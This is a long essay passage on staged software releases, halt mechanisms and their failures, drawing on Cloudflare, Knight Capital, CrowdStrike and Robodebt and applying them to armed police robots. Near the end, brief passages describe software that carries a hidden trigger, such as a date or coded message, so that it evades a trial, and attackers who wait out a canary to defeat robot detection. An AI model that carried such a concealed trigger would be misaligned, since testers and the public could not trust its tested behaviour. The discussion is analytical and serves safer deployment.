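The test closest to real use drew on a six-stage release at LinkedIn. Li and colleagues had only the averages and spread for each stage, so they simulated the individual users. With a budget of −1,500, part of it held back, and a tolerance of 1%, the method produced roughly the same schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgment. But LinkedIn's new version did slightly better than the old one in five stages and equally well in the other, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle a harmful release.

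### When the units affect one another

The method assumes that no unit's outcome depends on which version the other units have. Li and colleagues state this in a footnote, and it is probably the first assumption to fail on the street.

In Google's example from web services, a response from the canary changes the user's next request, which then goes to a control machine and makes it behave differently. A faulty canary can also slow down a database that both groups share. Both groups then get worse and the difference between them shrinks, so Google recommends checking them against absolute standards as well as against each other.

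Updated robots can distort the comparison with the control group by getting in the other robots' way. Suppose half the fleet has the new version. The updated robots cause two harms per thousand encounters instead of one, and because they keep stopping in the road, robots with the old version have to swerve around them and cause 1.5 instead of one. Comparing the groups gives an excess of 0.5 per thousand, but the true excess is 1 among the updated robots plus 0.5 among the others. The company would register only a third of the added harm, partly because the control group looks worse than it should and partly because the method counts only harm done by updated robots against the budget.

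Separating the groups by district would reduce this, but the districts may differ in traffic or weather. Separation might not work at all for machines that use force. If a new version makes police robots in one district rougher, people elsewhere may start running from every robot they see, whichever version it has.

Growing the release in stages can help detect the problem. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), which studies learning algorithms that share data, uses changes in overall performance as a release grows to judge whether the comparison between the groups points in the right direction. For the robots, this would mean checking whether accidents across the whole fleet rise as more robots get the update. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests a procedure that can decline to choose any version. Declining is sensible where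 nobody can separate the groups, though it delays good updates as well as bad ones.

*agent-risk* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that a modified AI agent does harm, partly by replaying recorded episodes. The limit stays valid when the results are checked at several planned points. But part of the proof still depends on the episodes being independent and having the same chance of harm, which would not be true of armed units responding to the same riot.

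### If the harm is a wrongful injury

In a LinkedIn release, B is an amount of lost business, but if the harm is wrongful injury, B is the number of people the authority is prepared to injure wrongly to release an update. With δ at 5%, up to one release in 20 may exceed that number, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

The standard version of the method also subtracts gains from losses. An update that wrongly injures 12 people but spares 15 others whom the old version would have injured uses none of the budget. Li and colleagues let the operator change what counts against the budget, so an authority could count only the injuries. It would then have to estimate, for each injured person, whether the old version would have injured them too.

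There is still a case for writing B down. Every schedule for releasing armed machines carries some risk of wrongful injury, whether or not anyone has calculated it, and a court or a parliament can question a stated number. But the method always chooses the largest stage that the budget allows, so it speeds up the rollout when part of the injury budget is unused. That is an efficient way to spend money, but it's hard to defend to the people in the next district, who would bear the added risk.

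The authority might instead demand a 95% chance that the canary wrongly injures no one. If the canary has n encounters, the chance of injury in each must then be below about 0.051/n. By the rule of three, the authority would need nearly 60 times that many injury-free encounters beforehand to show this with 95% confidence. For 100 units running for 15 hours, that is about 175,000 encounters, which would have to take place in simulations or on test sites, where no member of the public is at risk.

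## What stops a bad rollout, and how quickly?

A canary can show that an update is harmful, but the updated units keep doing harm until someone or something stops them. The robot company in the earlier example took half an hour to stop them. That figure was invented, but it was not pessimistic. In the three real failures in this section, at an internet network, a cloud service and a stockbroker, the halt came roughly 40 to 50 minutes after the harm began.

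### The parts of a halt

Suppose again that 50 delivery robots keep stopping in the middle of the road. A halt starts with a signal, meaning evidence that reaches someone who can act on it, such as an alarm that counts failed crossings. A person or a program then decides to stop the robots. The command goes out, and it takes effect once the robots have pulled over, which may take a while if some of them have lost their phone connection. During recovery, the company gets the robots working again and repairs whatever they damaged.

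Halt latency ends when the halt command takes effect. It doesn't include recovery, although people often continue to be harmed until recovery is finished. A faster alarm gains little if most of the delay comes after it. If the alarm sounds within five seconds and the engineer on call then needs 20 minutes to work out which program to switch off, cutting the five seconds to one saves too little time to be worth the money.

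### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own internet addresses. Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that traffic for those addresses should come to its network. If it withdraws the announcement, nobody can reach the services the customer runs at those addresses.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the outage to a new cleanup task meant to remove blocks of addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task requested the blocks awaiting deletion from a server but left the relevant field empty. The server ignored the empty field and returned every block, so the task began deleting them all. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out the irony that Cloudflare had written the task to replace a risky manual job, as part of its programme to make changes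 safer.

The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer ended it, an average of 22 a minute. The figures in the table are calculated as if it worked at a steady pace.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Blocks withdrawn so far |
|---|---|---|
| 17:56 | The task starts withdrawing blocks | 0 |
| 18:13 | Engineers start work on errors at one of Cloudflare's own websites | about 374 |
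| 18:21 | Cloudflare calls in the team responsible for the address system | about 550 |
| 18:46 | An engineer finds the task and ends it | about 1,100 |

Cloudflare had lost about 374 blocks when the alarm came at 18:13. It lost another 726 during the 33 minutes it took to stop the task, which is the halt latency in the earlier formula. Stopping the task at 18:13 would have reduced the total of 1,100 by two thirds. The latency was arguably longer than 33 minutes, because a program that counted withdrawals could have detected the problem well before 18:13.

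If the task had not been stopped, it would have withdrawn every block by about 21:12. It worked through the blocks gradually, so three quarters of them stayed online. The effect was similar to that of a staged rollout, though Cloudflare hadn't planned the deletion as one.

Recovery took far longer than the halt. From 19:19 many customers could restore their own blocks through Cloudflare's control panel, and Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks at around 20:20. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network. They finished at 23:03, five hours and seven minutes after the harm began. (Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, which doesn't match their own timeline.)

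By a rough calculation, about four fifths or more of the total time offline came after the engineer ended the task at 18:46. If the withdrawals were evenly spread over time, the lost blocks had been offline for an average of 25 minutes by then. They stayed offline for at least another half an hour, and in the worst cases for more than four hours.

Laravel, a web application host and one of the affected customers, noticed the failure at 18:42, four minutes before the halt (Laravel, 2026). Its monitoring detected the problem within minutes, so its addresses had probably been fine until about 18:35 or later. A halt at 18:30 would very likely have spared it the outage, which lasted about three and a quarter hours. At about 19:40 Laravel tried to restore its addresses through the control panel, as Cloudflare had advised, but found them locked.

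### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

Diagnosis took most of the 33 minutes. The responsible team joined at 18:21, identified the task 25 minutes later, and then ended it easily. An engineer who could freeze every change to the address system wouldn't have needed to know which change was at fault. A freeze would block harmless changes too, but customers could probably put up with that for an hour.

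*Automatic rollback* removes the person from the decision. Cloudflare now uses a system called Snapstone to bundle most internal configuration changes into packages, release each package gradually, monitor the health of the service during the release, and restore the previous configuration if the measurements get worse. But automatic rollback needs a previous version that it can restore. In February, Cloudflare kept its customers' settings in the same database that the live network used, so deleting a block from the database also removed it from the network. Engineers had to rebuild the old state from database copies.

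A *kill switch* is a control that turns off one function without reinstalling the software. Google needed one on 12 June 2025, when Service Control, the program that checks requests to its cloud services against customers' quotas and policies, crashed worldwide. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduces on its status page, the policy checks recently added to the program had a "red-button" that could turn them off. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and the program crashed on reading it.

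According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Cyber Security News reports that they deployed the kill switch within 40 minutes. So up to half an hour may have passed between finding the cause and turning the function off, even though the switch had been built in advance for that function. ilert's *Postmortem Library* reports that most regions recovered within two hours of the start, but one large American region took longer because retries of failed requests overloaded it.

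Google's outage began everywhere at once, so a faster halt would have shortened it but couldn't have limited its reach. Cloudflare's fault spread gradually, so each minute cut from the time to halt it would have kept 22 more blocks online.

A *circuit breaker* automatically stops a process that acts too fast or too widely, whatever the reason. Tuber and Trumic propose one that would detect, for example, a rapid series of withdrawals and block further changes from reaching the network. The breaker needs a layer between the database and the network where it can interrupt the flow of changes. Cloudflare planned to build that layer by taking snapshots of the database and releasing them in stages, as it does with its other changes. Signs that customers' own services are failing could also trip the breaker.

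Tuber and Trumic don't give a threshold for the breaker. If it had tripped at 50 withdrawals within ten minutes, it would have stopped the February task after a little over two minutes, with 50 blocks offline instead of 1,100. A customer who wanted to withdraw 60 blocks at once would have to wait for an engineer to approve it, which seems acceptable.

Circuit breakers are much less useful against faults that do harm slowly. England's faulty speed cameras malfunctioned so rarely that they would not have exceeded any sensible limit on activations.

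### Fail stale, fail open and fail closed

If a unit receives a configuration it can't read, it has to do something while it waits for help. Cloudflare distinguishes three options.

A system that *fails stale* keeps using the last configuration that worked. One that *fails open* carries on without the function that broke, so a website whose filter for automated visitors has failed lets everyone in. One that *fails closed* refuses to act, so the website turns everyone away until the filter works again.

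Cloudflare's network now "fails stale" where possible, meaning that it keeps using the old configuration when a new one is bad. If it has no usable old configuration, it either serves traffic with reduced functions or stops serving it, whichever is better. The global outage of November 2025 began with a bad data file for the system that detects bots. Under the new rules, the network would keep using the old file. If it had lost the old file, it would let traffic through without checking for bots, because a few extra bots do less harm than an unreachable website. A program that checks passwords should instead fail closed, refusing access when it cannot check them.

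Failing stale is a good default for a bot filter, because yesterday's list of suspicious visitors is nearly as good as today's. It would be a bad default for the motorway cameras, because a camera that lost contact with the signs and kept enforcing the last speed limit it received would fine people under a limit that no longer applied. The English cameras had much the same fault. A camera that loses contact with the signs ought to fail closed and record nobody.

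If a police robot checks a list of arrest warrants before detaining someone, failing stale, or relying on an old copy of the list, could mean detaining a man whose warrant a judge cancelled that morning. Failing open would mean detaining people without checking the list. Failing closed, or detaining no one until the list is available, looks much safer, as long as the robot can let go of someone it is already holding. It is harder to say whether a weapon can safely do nothing in the middle of a fight, and a later section covers that question.

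### When the outage takes the tools with it

A faulty rollout may break the systems that carry the command to stop it. Cloudflare uses its own security products to control its engineers' access to its systems, so a failure of the whole network could lock out the people trying to repair it. The company had emergency "break glass" access, but only a handful of people could use it, and it reached only some of the tools.

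After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare created backup ways to authorise engineers for 18 key services and wrote emergency scripts for them. On 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff, because people need practice to use such procedures under pressure. Letting more people bypass the normal controls also increases the number of people an attacker could impersonate, but Cloudflare decided that the risk of being locked out was worse.

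A robot company would face the same problem if it sent the stop command through the program it had just updated. The faulty robots might then be the ones that couldn't receive the command, so the receiver should be separate from the software that changes most often.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled around a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because a software release had missed one server. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

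Knight's order router split large "parent" orders from its other systems into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

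In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that was due to start at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages, on a few servers each day. A technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the technician's work, and nobody noticed.

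When the programme began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter that should have stopped it was gone. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router made more than four million trades, totalling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

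Knight had a signal long before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limit for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

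Knight's technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still had Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

Knight's staff presumably thought they were rolling back to a version that worked. The old software had worked in July, but only because no order carried the flag, and by 1 August some orders did. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses whatever their cause. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved strangely and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a system.

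### Limits checked before each order

The SEC already had a rule for this, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 and largely in force from July 2011. The Knight case was its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), and Knight agreed to pay $12 million.

The rule requires brokers to have systems that check each order before it reaches the market. The systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Because the systems block these orders in advance, no one has to notice the fault, find its cause or decide to stop, and the halt latency is in principle close to zero.

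Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The position grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, counting both the shares Knight owned and those it owed, so at a steady pace it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds if it had blocked further orders. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

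One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses grew too large. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk mistakenly kept using test data to quote prices after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

How well a limit works depends on the number chosen for it. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists the failings its examiners find. Some firms set limits too high for their business, leave certain types of order out of the checks, or raise a limit for the day without making sure that it goes back down. FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order outright, from soft blocks, which hold it until a person reviews and releases it. It recommends that firms write down the steps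 for releasing an order and have a supervisor check the reasons given, since a soft block gives no protection if staff release every order without reviewing it.

Limits like these bound the size of a mistake but don't block bad orders that fall within them, so a broker may still lose money steadily through orders that are each an acceptable size and price. The equivalent for a machine that fines people would be a maximum number of fines a day, which would stop a camera that suddenly fined everybody but not one that fined the wrong driver every few months.

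### Halting a whole market

Regulators also rely on halts that stop all trading at once. Halting a stock market is an easier case than halting a machine that uses force, because trading can stop for 15 minutes without anyone being hurt. Even so, regulators have repeatedly changed the thresholds that trigger a halt.

Under current US rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13% before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made these rules permanent and describes their history.

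The first rules followed the crash of October 1987 and set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19%. These fixed thresholds became outdated as share prices rose, and by July 1996 the same falls were worth only 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but in October 1997 a fall of 4.5% still halted trading. The industry thought the halt unjustified, and regulators switched to percentages of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, prices dropped 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt, and in 2012 regulators lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

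In 2012 regulators also approved limits for individual shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes bands that prevent trades more than 5% away from a share's price over the previous five minutes, or 10% for less heavily traded shares, with a five-minute pause for larger moves. Knight's trades contributed to moves of more than 5% in 75 shares over as long as 45 minutes, and a price that drifts slowly enough can stay inside the bands because they move with it.

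The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The mechanism worked well. Exchanges opened a joint conference call before each halt, and all of the more than 9,000 shares stopped trading promptly. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them, even though the halts were well prepared and the markets were designed to carry them out.

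Whether the halts calmed the market is much less clear. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found that prices became steadier after the halts, and the New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had worked as intended. The SEC judged the calming effect inconclusive, though it saw no sign that the halts had done harm. Three of the four halts came at the start of the trading day, so there was no baseline for comparison, and prices usually swing most in the first minutes and then settle anyway. For some shares, the swings grew after trading resumed.

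The prospect of a halt could hasten the selling that the halt is meant to interrupt. If traders expect the market to close at 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%, which pushes the price to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee recommended raising the first American threshold to 10%, because evidence from China suggested that selling pressure grew as the market approached a 7% limit.

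The working group saw no magnet effect in the American data. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts it fell further after trading resumed, to lows of between 8% and 12.2%, short of the 13% threshold. The group took this to mean that prices had settled at a level unrelated to the thresholds. This is reasonable evidence against a strong magnet effect at 13%, but thin evidence against one at 7%, because on four of the five days when the index fell by at least 6%, it went on to trigger the halt. Those were also days of very bad news, so the record is consistent with either a magnet effect or a market that would have fallen that far anyway.

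South Korea's main stock index, the KOSPI, triggers a 20-minute trading halt when it falls 8% and stays there for a minute, with further thresholds at 15% and 20%, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). Traders can cancel orders during the halt but not place new ones. On 7 July 2026 the exchange suspended automated sell orders for five minutes at 10:23 in the morning, then halted all trading at 1:51 in the afternoon. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts this as the sixth such halt of the year and the twelfth in the exchange's history. By 29 July there had been eight that year, the latest after investors lost faith in technology companies' spending on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The halts don't resolve investors' doubts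 about that spending, and we can't know whether the index would have fallen further without them.

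## Which faults pass every stage?

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the change goes through the stages and the fault appears there. Some harmful changes never go through the stages. Others pass because the stages lack the condition that triggers the fault, such as a particular date, a large number of other units or an enemy.

### Changes that skip the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs so deep inside Windows that a crash takes down the whole computer. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and other customers could choose which of their machines got the latest version. But, as The Stack pointed out, the small data files that describe new kinds of attack did not go through these stages. On 19 July 2024 one of those files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it.

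CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February version of the program. The format for one type of data file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, as it did in the tests and in the first files that customers received. July's file had a specific entry in that field, so the program looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its data and crashed. The crash came the next time Windows reported a certain kind of traffic between programs, so releasing the file to a small group of computers first would probably have revealed the fault quickly. New files now go to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with bake time in between, and customers can decide when and where to accept them.

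Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a gradual change to the permissions on a database. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file for the bot detector, but each new file went to the entire network at once (Cloudflare, 2025). On the updated parts of the database, the query returned duplicate rows. These pushed the file, which normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, past the software's limit of 200.

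The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the whole network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, about three hours after the errors began, and restored an earlier good file.

On 5 December Cloudflare was releasing a fix for a serious security flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, the fix caused an error in an internal testing tool, so engineers turned the tool off with a global kill switch. That instruction reached every server at once and triggered a bug in Cloudflare's older traffic-handling software. About 28% of the company's web traffic failed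 for 25 minutes. Cloudflare afterwards built Snapstone, a gradual-release system that handles both data files and control flags such as this kill switch.

The December case shows a problem with relying on halts. A kill switch has to work everywhere at once, but flipping it is also a change, and it may put the units into a state that nobody has tried. Operators can reduce this risk by using the switch on small groups of units when there is no emergency.

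In all three cases, the operator was in a hurry because of attackers. CrowdStrike's files and Cloudflare's bot data describe threats that change quickly, and the React fix was rushed out to protect against people who might exploit the flaw. An army or police force would feel the same pressure to send out, within minutes, a new description of whom to target, and an enemy could create that pressure on purpose.

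People also bypass the stages. On 7 October 2025 a defect at Azure Front Door produced a bad set of customer data, and the protective system blocked it. Tiwari and colleagues report that two days later Microsoft's engineers cleaned up the stuck data manually, which skipped the protection. The data spread and crashed servers, mostly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since required clean-up work to go through the same stages as everything else.

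### Faults that wait for a trigger

In the second Azure outage that month, on 29 October, each server loaded a bad configuration, reported success, and only later ran a clean-up step that crashed. By then the configuration had replaced the stored copy labelled "last known good", which the automatic rollback relied on. Reloading the settings from scratch took about four and a half hours. Microsoft now makes servers finish the clean-up before they report success, and expects any such fault to show within ten seconds. This is a good remedy when the software's own schedule causes the delay, but it can't make a fault show sooner if the fault depends on an event in the outside world.

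The fault behind Google's cloud outage of June 2025 passed through a staged rollout because nothing triggered it. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the policy checks that later crashed on blank fields went out region by region from 29 May. The faulty part ran only when someone entered a certain kind of policy, which first happened two weeks later. A longer bake time would have helped only if someone had entered such a policy during it. Brooker remarks that some problems take longer to appear than anyone is willing to wait.

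Location can also trigger a fault. In February 2007, twelve US Air Force F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. According to Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007), their navigation and communications systems failed several hours into the flight, as they crossed the International Date Line. Restarting the systems did not help, and tanker aircraft escorted the fighters back to Hawaii. The Air Force confirmed a software problem with the navigation system but, citing operational security, did not answer FlightGlobal's question about the date line. Crossing the date line is a plausible cause, but the Air Force never publicly confirmed it.

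If this account is right, the fault could not appear over the American mainland, so no number of flights there would have revealed it. The Air Force had tested the F-22 extensively in California and Nevada in the late 1990s, and had bought more than 80 of them. Thomas Christie, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that with software this complex it is "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything". The crews got home because the weather was good and nobody was shooting, but in combat, twelve aircraft could have lost their instruments together.

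A combination of ordinary events can also trigger a fault. In October 2026 one of Google's British data centres lost power because its emergency generators didn't start. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the building had two mains supplies and staff had disconnected one of them for repairs after a generator test. When a cable fault cut the other, the generator controller measured voltage on the disconnected line, upstream of the open switch, and treated the building as powered. A standby controller ran identical logic and failed in the same way. Staff then tried to switch the load to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked that for the same reason. The generators would presumably have started if the power had failed while both lines were connected.

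### Faults that need a crowd

During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests are harmless when they come from one car or ten, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many asked at once that a backlog built up and some answers came late.

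The same thing could happen to the delivery robots. Suppose a new version makes them ask for confirmation at dark crossings, and 20 staff can each answer two questions a minute. In a blackout, each robot asks once every ten minutes.

| Robots with the new version | Questions in ten minutes | Answers in ten minutes | Robots left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 | 400 possible, 100 needed | 0 |
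| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |

A canary of 100 robots would pass even if a blackout happened during the trial. If a blackout happened after the whole fleet was updated, 9,600 robots would be left waiting for an answer, and the last would get one four hours later. Google warns that faults of this sort typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour misses them.

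Units can also get in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking other taxis, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then announced a fleet-wide update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. An ordinary week of driving would reveal little about whether the update works.

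The British data centre had a similar problem after it lost power. Customers' programs and Google's own systems automatically moved their work to the two neighbouring zones. This works when one customer moves alone, but so much work arrived at once that it filled the spare capacity there, and services in buildings that had never lost power began to return errors.

### Opponents who choose their moment

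A canary on 100 of 10,000 units is a poor guide to the other 9,900 if someone is choosing the inputs, because the two groups may not encounter the same things. Suppose a man finds that a certain pattern on his jacket makes the new version of a police robot fail to detect him. If he uses it during the canary, he evades at most 100 robots and may give the trick away. If he waits until the rollout is finished, it works on all 10,000. He can also practise on the canary robots while he waits.

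Documented cases of attackers waiting out a staged rollout are hard to find, so we can only guess how often this would happen. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because the next release may remove the weakness by accident or somebody else may use it first. An army preparing for a war is more likely to wait than a gang that wants to rob a warehouse tonight.

Hostile conditions are also hard to reproduce in a trial. An American general said in early 2007 that the intense jamming used against roadside bombs could corrupt radio traffic and blind some surveillance sensors, and Government Executive reported that nobody had tested the F-22 in such conditions. Radar from US Navy ships in the Chesapeake Bay had recently overwhelmed F-22 sensors by accident.

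Someone who writes or tampers with the software can also make a behaviour depend on a later signal, such as a date or a coded message. A trial that ends before the signal arrives will not reveal that behaviour.

### What a clean record on patrol is worth

For a machine that uses force, the situations that matter most are rare. Suppose a city has a protest large enough to involve its police robots once every two years on average, and it tests new software for six weeks. The trial has about a 6% chance of including such a protest. Even a year-long trial would have only a 39% chance, and the protest might happen outside the district where the canary units work.

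Suppose the robots have 100,000 encounters on patrol without wrongly injuring anyone. By the rule of three, the police can be fairly confident that the rate of wrongful injury on patrol is below three in 100,000. But this record is compatible with almost any rate at a protest. If the rate there were one in 50, an afternoon with 5,000 encounters would injure about 100 people. Every robot would probably have the new version by then, so the first protest would in effect be a test of the whole fleet.

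A bad patrol record is a good reason to stop, because a robot that mistakes phones for pistols on a quiet street will probably do so in a crowd as well. A good record is much weaker evidence that the robots will be safe at a protest, which combines most of the conditions described above. Many robots work close together, they may all request permission from the same few officers at once, the phone network may be overloaded, and some people in the crowd may be trying to provoke the robots.

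How a robot would respond to an unlawful order is even harder to test on patrol. A robot that obeys every order and one that refuses to fire on peaceful people would have identical records until someone ordered them to fire on peaceful people. If the monitoring only checked whether robots do as they are told, the usual measures would then mark the robot that refused as faulty.

### What partly helps

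**Simulation** can produce a thousand protests in a night with no one at risk, but it covers only the events its designers thought of. Google makes the same point about artificial traffic, which exercises a lot of code but can miss faults that appear only in events left out of the test. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases for the faulty feature had a wildcard in the 21st field.

One way around this is fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both turned to it after their outages. It works well for finding crashes, which a computer can recognise on its own. But a program doesn't crash when its simulated robot arrests the wrong person, so someone has to decide which of a thousand simulated arrests were wrong. Shadow mode, which runs the new version on real inputs without letting it act, uses real people instead of simulated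 ones, but it too is limited to what happens during the trial.

**Exercises** test the equipment and the people together. After its power failure, Google deliberately cut the mains supply to check that the generators would start, and had staff practise the emergency procedure twice per shift. This was much more demanding than the quarterly test before the outage. But staff had disconnected the second supply because of a fault found in the quarterly test, so exercises also need to cover the building during repairs.

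A police force could hire several hundred people to act as a crowd, and pay some of them to try to fool the robots. But hired crowds don't panic, and nobody in them has just seen a friend get hurt. Unlawful orders are easier to rehearse. The force, or better an outside inspector, could send the robots orders they ought to refuse, and count how many they do refuse. The test would have to be done without live ammunition. Also, a robot that refuses an obviously criminal order may still obey one that comes with a plausible excuse.

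**Keeping part of the fleet on the old version** limits how many units a missed fault can reach. Microsoft now runs a separate fleet for its own critical services, with day-old configuration. A day would be long enough for some delayed crashes to show up elsewhere first, but not for a fault that appears only during a protest. If a police force keeps a fifth of its robots on the old version, it avoids at most about a fifth of the harm and leaves known flaws in those robots unrepaired.

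The fault may also be in the old version. In Cloudflare's December outage, the bug was in the older software, as Cyber Daily reported. In November both versions failed. Customers on the new version saw errors, while the old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, which meant a likely bot. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. A police robot that silently classed everyone as a suspect would be far more dangerous than one that broke down.

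CrowdStrike and Cloudflare learned to stage data files as well as software, and commanders could stage their orders too. An order to clear a square would go to ten robots first, and the others would receive it only after a person had watched what the ten did. If the order is unlawful, this gives somebody a chance to object before the whole fleet acts on it.

A first stage of ten armed robots can still kill people, and an order to shoot one particular man needs only one robot. Commanders will also want a way to skip the delay between stages in real emergencies, and they may come to use it for everything, as Microsoft's engineers used theirs for a clean-up. A series of orders may also pass every stage even if each one is staged. Azure's failure of 29 October came from a sequence of changes, and an authority could order a curfew, then photographs of everyone who breaks it, then the arrest of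 everyone in the photographs. The first ten robots enforcing the curfew would look like an ordinary patrol.

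## Can machines that use force be released in stages?

Machines that use force can be released in stages, and armies, police forces and at least one welfare department have released them this way. But engineers developed canary releases for web servers, where a failure does little harm, shows up in a log within seconds and affects users who are much like all the others. Hardly anyone cares which users get the new version first. All of these conditions can fail for a machine that fines, arrests or shoots people.

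### Harm that nobody can take back

Google counts a canary's failures against an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service can have and still meet its reliability target. A site with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for about 43 minutes a month, and if the canary is small enough, engineers can keep one running all the time without exceeding that. This works because failed page loads are interchangeable and the user can try again. But Brooker warned that rollback can't repair a data leak. It can't undo a wrongful shooting either.

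Fines look like the easy case, because an authority can pay them back. Australia has tested that on a large scale.

### Robodebt

An automated scheme that the press called "Robodebt" demanded money back from Australians who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The scheme took the pay employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had declared, the scheme treated the person as overpaid.

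Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaged over the year, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so unless she can prove otherwise, she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, shows that officials had early warnings. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces it in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might conflict with the law, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an official, Tenille Collins, also had reservations about putting the plan forward without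 testing. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging.

The scheme then went through stages, at least on paper.

| Date | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pilot | 1,000 people |
| July 2016 | Limited online release | About 1,000 people in its last part |
| From September 2016 | Full online release | About 20,000 letters a week |
| 27 January 2017 | Debts based on averaging so far | 99,404 people |
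| 2020 | Government promises refunds | About 381,000 people |

Before Robodebt, staff had checked about 20,000 such files a year by hand, so the full release sent out a year's work every week.

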